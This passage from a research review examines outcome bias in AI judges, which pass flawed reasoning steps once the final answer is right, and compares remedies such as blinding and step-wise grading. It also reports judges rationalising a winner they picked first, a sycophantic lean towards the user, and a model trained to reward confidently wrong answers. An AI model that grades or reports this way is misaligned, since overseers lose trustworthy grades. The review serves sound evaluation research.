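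Final answers also influenced this training, and the comparison can't isolate their effect. GPT-5 wrote the checklists after comparing "correct" and "flawed" attempts, which the researchers had sorted by final answer, so a badly reasoned attempt with the right answer counted as correct. The judge was GPT-oss-20B, which passed most of the VAIR solutions that had missing or shuffled steps. Training with step grades can evidently work even when the judge has serious blind spots, but we don't know how much better it would have worked without them.

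A judge's own training can reward right verdicts reached for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2026) studies judges that choose the better of two responses. "Outcome" here means whether the judge's choice matches a human's, not whether a solution's answer is correct. The paper measures rationale consistency, the share of a human expert's specific reasons that the judge also gives.

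For example, a user asked for short advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same response as the expert. o3 matched three of the expert's four reasons, including that the other response broke the length limit and left out the app's name. o3-mini matched none, and cited features such as the emoji as strengths. The best of the 19 models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

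Wang and colleagues then trained judges with two different rewards. One depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, so a judge received no reward for a correct verdict with no matching reasons.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general tasks | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
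| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Judges trained only on verdicts gave worse reasons than they had before training, and Wang and colleagues suggest that these judges often picked a winner first and then praised it. This resembles confirming a final answer and then excusing the steps that led to it. Training on reasons also improved the verdicts, raising a 14-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9%. When the researchers used a larger judge of each kind to train another model, the judge trained on reasons produced the better model. But these experiments tested preferences between responses, not whether a correct final answer made the judges more lenient about flawed steps.

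The ToolComp experiments compare process and outcome supervision more directly. A reward model trained on step labels was better at picking the best of several attempts than one trained on final results, by 19% for attempts from a base model and 11% for attempts from a fine-tuned one. For this training data, a language model judged each step in place of the annotators, before the next step existed. But the step labels also contained more detail than a single label for the result, so the gain may not come from grading steps without seeing the result at all.

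None of these training runs isolated the bias, because none kept the judge, the problems and the amount of feedback the same while changing only how much the step grades depended on the final answer.

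## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

Telling a judge to ignore the final answer takes almost no effort, but the most direct test suggests that it isn't enough. Hiding the answer should work better, although a judge may be able to infer it from the steps. Training judges on flawed solutions with correct answers addresses the problem most directly, but it requires the most resources and can teach a judge to report faults that don't exist.

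| Remedy | Evidence on outcome bias in judges | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the judge to ignore the answer | Four models still passed many flawed solutions | Almost none |
| Hiding the answer | No direct test | Loses a useful warning |
| Showing only the earlier steps | In use, but without a comparison | One call per step |
| Consulting a blinded copy | Untested here (tests covered race, gender and siding with the user) | At least one extra call |
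| Asking for several estimates | Untested here (one test of hindsight about everyday events) | Less accurate answers from some models |
| Training on hidden flaws | Better detection, but no measure of the bias itself | Labels, computing and false alarms |

### Telling the judge to ignore the answer

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tried two prompts on four open-weight models. The first had the 0-to-3 rubric and six graded examples. The second was much shorter, asked only for "Correct" or "Incorrect", and added a "crucial rule" that a solution with gaps, invalid steps or invented premises must fail even if its final answer is right. With both prompts, all four models were still much worse at grading the VAIR solutions than at solving the problems. The rule may have helped a little, but its effect can't be separated from the effects of changing the scale and dropping the examples.

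Telling the judge what to check may work better. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, judge a scripted customer-support agent. In 200 runs, the agent made a mistake that left its final reply unchanged, such as refunding a customer without checking that they were eligible. When told to check each step, the judge flagged all 200 of these runs and none of 100 clean ones. When it saw the same steps but was asked only about the reply, it flagged the faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the clean ones, down from 100. However, this judge could compare each action against a written procedure, which a judge looking for a missing step in a mathematical argument doesn't have.

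In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether instructions reduce the bias when outcomes are due purely to chance. Eleven models read about an agent that had sensibly used the more reliable of two tools, which then failed. Each model wrote a lesson from this, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full record of both tools' reliability before choosing a tool for the next run.

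| What the fresh session read | How often it chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson written with the standard instruction | 11.6% |
| A lesson written with a note on decision quality | 7.5% |
| A lesson written with a neutral instruction and an option to change nothing | 3.1% |

The note asked the writer to consider whether the decision was sound given what the agent had known, and pointed out that one outcome isn't by itself evidence either way. Neither remedy met the study's preregistered standard for reducing harm in every model where that standard applied. All the failures were random, so the study can't show whether the remedies would make a model slow to learn from informative failures. The models were also writing advice, not grading reasoning, so the results are indirect evidence about judges.

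The lessons did less harm in tasks where the record stated that failures were independent, with an effect of about 4 percentage points compared with 18 in the other tasks. This fits the earlier suggestion that outcomes have less influence when a vignette states the odds, although a prompt can't always include that kind of fact.

Instructions to ignore the outcome may fail because a model can't reliably act as if it didn't know something. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) gave nine models 470 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before a certain date. The instruction wasn't a good substitute for real ignorance. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied judges that had seen an earlier score. In the one combination of model and task tested, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect of that score. Anchoring is a different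 bias from outcome bias, so this result doesn't settle whether a warning would help judges that know the outcome.

### Hiding the answer

In blinded judging, the judge grades the reasoning without receiving the result. Deleting the last line may not be enough, because the answer often appears earlier too. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) describes a more thorough procedure, in which GPT-4o replaces every mention of the answer, including equivalent forms, with a blank, but keeps mentions that only restate the problem. The researchers designed this procedure for other experiments, and nobody appears to have measured a judge's outcome bias with and without it.

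How well masking hides the final answer depends on the steps left visible. The shuffled solution about Jake's 52-hour show contains "52-33=19", so masking the 19 achieves nothing, since any judge can do the subtraction. In the flawed solution about the 60-mile bicycle trip, the masked text would go from "40 miles remain" straight to a blank. The judge could still work out that the right answer is 25, but it couldn't tell whether the student got 25, so it couldn't excuse the missing subtraction because the answer matched. Blinding might help most with missing steps like this one, which are also the flaws that judges miss most often.

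A team can check whether the masking works by giving the masked solution to a fresh copy of the judge and asking it to fill in the blanks. If the copy usually succeeds, the masking doesn't hide the answer. A weaker judge would be less able to recover the answer, but it would probably also be worse at checking the steps.

Blinding also withholds useful evidence from the judge. In the earlier invented example, a judge that finds no flaw should put the probability that the steps are sound at about 0.93. Learning that the final answer is wrong should lower this to about 0.50, which is a good reason to check the steps again.

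A developer could still use wrong answers as a sign of flawed reasoning by rechecking every solution that has a wrong answer and no reported flaw. This would make the grades more accurate overall. But the second check would find extra flaws only in solutions with wrong answers, so the grading would again be more lenient towards flawed solutions with right answers.

### Showing only the earlier steps

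Another way to blind a judge is to have it grade each step before it sees the next. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) used this method to grade agents that handled customer requests or wrote code for data analysis. For each step, the judge saw what the agent knew at that point and what the agent did next. It did not see later steps or its own verdicts on other steps.

Human annotators then reviewed the steps that the judges had flagged. They agreed with the strongest judge about 88% of the time on where the error was, and about 65% of the time on why it was an error. Because they reviewed only flagged steps, these figures don't show how many errors the judge missed. The study also didn't compare these judges with one that saw the whole run.

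The annotators themselves saw everything, including what happened later, which gave them more evidence but also exposed them to hindsight bias. They might have dismissed a judge's warning about a risky step because the step did no harm.

Grading each step separately takes more compute. A ten-step solution takes ten calls, and because each call includes all the earlier steps, the judge reads 55 steps in total instead of 10. Grading this way can also make the judge too quick to flag steps. In one example from the dataset, a judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step that the agent needed for its later work.

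Scoring steps this way also does not help a judge detect every kind of flaw. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B uses this method, but it failed to detect the flaw in about half of the VAIR solutions with a missing step.

### Consulting a blinded copy

A model can also send a redacted version of its task to a fresh copy of itself and use the copy's verdict. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models made 65 kinds of yes-or-no decision about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers compared each model's answers with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt.

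The table shows the average distance from the blinded answer in logits, a scale based on the odds of a "yes". A shift of 3.85 logits multiplies or divides those odds by about 47.

| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no special instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
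| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The instructions reduced some of the systematic preferences for particular groups but moved individual answers further from the blinded answers. Giving the model its blinded copy's verdict worked much better. Its answers were then closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

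In the second task, the model had to side with the user or with someone else in 60 disputes, and the blinded copy wasn't told which party was the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 79% of the time, but more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). A judge that consults a blinded copy might likewise overrule it when the final answer is correct. Using the copy's grade directly would be safer.

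Christian and Mazor didn't test this remedy on information about outcomes, which may be harder to hide than race or gender. A copy of the model may be able to work out a hidden answer by solving the mathematics problem itself, whereas it can't deduce an applicant's race from a well-redacted loan file. Developers would also have to set up the redaction themselves, because the models often didn't. Even when instructed to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy only 24% of the time.

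### Grading before the result, or with the result changed

A judge can grade the steps first, then grade them again after being given the result. The first grade is blinded, so any change shows how much the result affected the grade for that solution. A team could send the solutions with large changes to a human reviewer. This method requires grading each solution twice.

The team should save the first grade and not replace it with the second. In the hindsight experiments on GPT-4 and other models from 2023, the models' judgments shifted once they learned the outcome, even though they could see their own earlier estimates. Christian and Mazor's models did badly when the redacted version came after the original, so the blinded grade should come first or in a separate conversation.

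Alternatively, the judge can grade a solution twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Averaging the two grades for each earlier step prevents any solution from benefiting from its own result. This doubles the number of calls and doesn't help with flaws the judge misses both times, as the judges in the VAIR study sometimes did.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduces bias. The hindsight experiment used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Models estimated the probability of an outcome either without knowing what happened, or after being told that it happened and instructed to disregard this.

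Single estimates showed little hindsight bias to remove. Jhang formally tested for it in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four rated the outcome as slightly *less* likely after learning that it had happened. The instruction may have made the models overcorrect, but it doesn't fully explain the result. In the higher setting of Gemini, estimates were about 4 points too low with the instruction and would still have been about 3 points too low without it. The wording of the question, which asked the model to reconstruct an earlier prediction, may also have contributed.

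Asking for five estimates brought that Gemini setting closer to zero, from about −4 to 0.5. But the format had mixed effects in another test, where the models were told what had happened and asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. It moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 10.7 points further from 100% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers 4.2 points closer. None of these tests involved grading, so the format is untested as a remedy for judges.

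### Training judges to find hidden flaws

Developers can train a judge on the cases it gets wrong. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three ways to detect flawed reasoning behind a correct answer: a process reward model, Qwen3-4B prompted with a list of the kinds of flaw to look for, and a model trained to grade solutions against a rubric. The paper reports that the rubric-trained model was the most accurate. Listing flaws in the prompt was therefore less effective than specialised training, at least for a model as small as Qwen3-4B.

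*FAPO* (2025) trained a reward model to locate errors in solutions with correct answers, and used it in reinforcement learning. It found that these flawed solutions kept appearing throughout training. Early on, when the model being trained could rarely produce a sound solution, rewarding flawed ones helped it improve faster, so strict grading from the start might slow training. Later, the same rewards could reinforce unreliable reasoning. The method therefore lets the model learn from flawed solutions at first and shifts towards sound ones as the model improves.

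A judge rewarded only for finding faults could learn to report faults that don't exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier to identify problems in mathematical proofs, then added "meta-verification", a second check on whether those problems are real. According to the paper, this greatly reduced the number of invented problems. Proofs often have no final answer to match, so they are good training material for a judge that relies too much on answers. But the paper aimed to improve proofs and doesn't report whether the verifier became less sensitive to outcomes.

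*ScalePRM* (2025) trains process reward models on step labels from a verifier without access to the correct answer. Unlike Monte Carlo labels, these labels don't depend directly on the final answer, though the verifier may still solve the problem itself.

The same paper shows the danger of removing the result from training altogether. It describes a method that instead rewards a model for being certain of its own answers. After 150 training steps, accuracy collapsed because the model had learned to give confidently wrong answers. Developers therefore have good reason to keep checking final answers, but a separate program can do this, so the judge grading the steps doesn't need to know the result.

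Training on step labels or using a larger model doesn't always reduce the bias. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, neither GenPRM-7B, which writes out a check of each paragraph, nor Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B did better on the VAIR solutions than the 7B Qwen model. The training data may need to contain the flaws that judges overlook, such as missing steps. The developers of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, the best judges in the paper's main test, may already have found training methods that help, though the paper offers this only as speculation.

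### An audit for a team's own judge

A team can measure the bias in its own judge with about 100 problems from the judge's normal work. Each problem needs a sound solution in which the answer appears only in the last line. The judge should also attempt the problems, ideally failing about half, because the team needs both problems it solved and problems it failed to interpret the results for hidden answers.

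An expert copies each solution and introduces one flaw, such as a deleted step or an unsupported claim, leaving the other lines unchanged. The expert then marks the first step that no longer follows, which is the step after the gap if a step was deleted. The marked step must come before the last line.

Each of the 200 solutions has three versions, which end with the right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. The judge sees each version in a separate conversation and grades every step. The team ignores the grade for the last line, because a wrong answer there is a real error. Running each of the 600 versions three times takes 1,800 calls and shows how much the grades vary by chance.

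Suppose the results are as follows (these numbers are invented):

| Ending | Marked step flagged in the flawed copy | Same step flagged in the sound original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| No answer | 65% | 6% | 59 points |
| Wrong answer | 75% | 20% | 55 points |

If a pass counts as 1 and a flag as 0, B, the measure of outcome bias, is 0.25 for flawed steps and 0.15 for sound ones. This judge passes flawed steps more often when the answer is right, and flags sound steps more often when the answer is wrong.

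The last column is what Mohammadi calls paired discrimination, the flag rate for faulty work minus the flag rate for its clean original. A high flag rate for faulty work can be misleading on its own. One of Mohammadi's judges saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply, but it still flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with faults that weren't visible there, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the clean versions just as often, so it hadn't detected the faults. In the invented results, changing the right answer to a wrong one raises the flag rate by 25 points for flawed steps and 15 points for sound ones, so paired discrimination improves by only 10 points.

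Hiding the right answer raises the share of flaws this judge catches by 15 percentage points, with hardly any extra false alarms. The team should measure this effect separately for problems the judge can and can't solve. If hiding the answer helps only with the problems it can't solve, the judge is probably working out the answers to the others itself, and the team will need a different remedy for those.

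The last column also shows when a judge has a low B only because it rejects almost everything. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was another of Mohammadi's judges, flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all of the clean ones, so its difference was near zero.

With 100 problems, the 25-point gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points, assuming about 30 verdicts change with the ending. The three runs of each version don't count as extra problems. Rare mistakes are harder to rule out. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, a 3.6% rate would make nearly half of its flags false.

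The calls are cheap. Nakayashiki paid $543 for about 124,000, so 1,800 would cost about $8 at that price, although long solutions and reasoning would cost more. Expert time will probably be the main expense. The annotators for Pisupati and colleagues took 20 to 30 minutes per run, and at 20 minutes each, 100 problems would take about 33 hours.

Flaws that experts create may differ from the ones models make on their own, so the team should also collect some real model solutions that have flawed steps but correct answers, and test them with the same three endings. It can then try a remedy on new problems. A remedy is worth adopting if the judge catches more flaws in solutions with correct answers without flagging many more sound steps.
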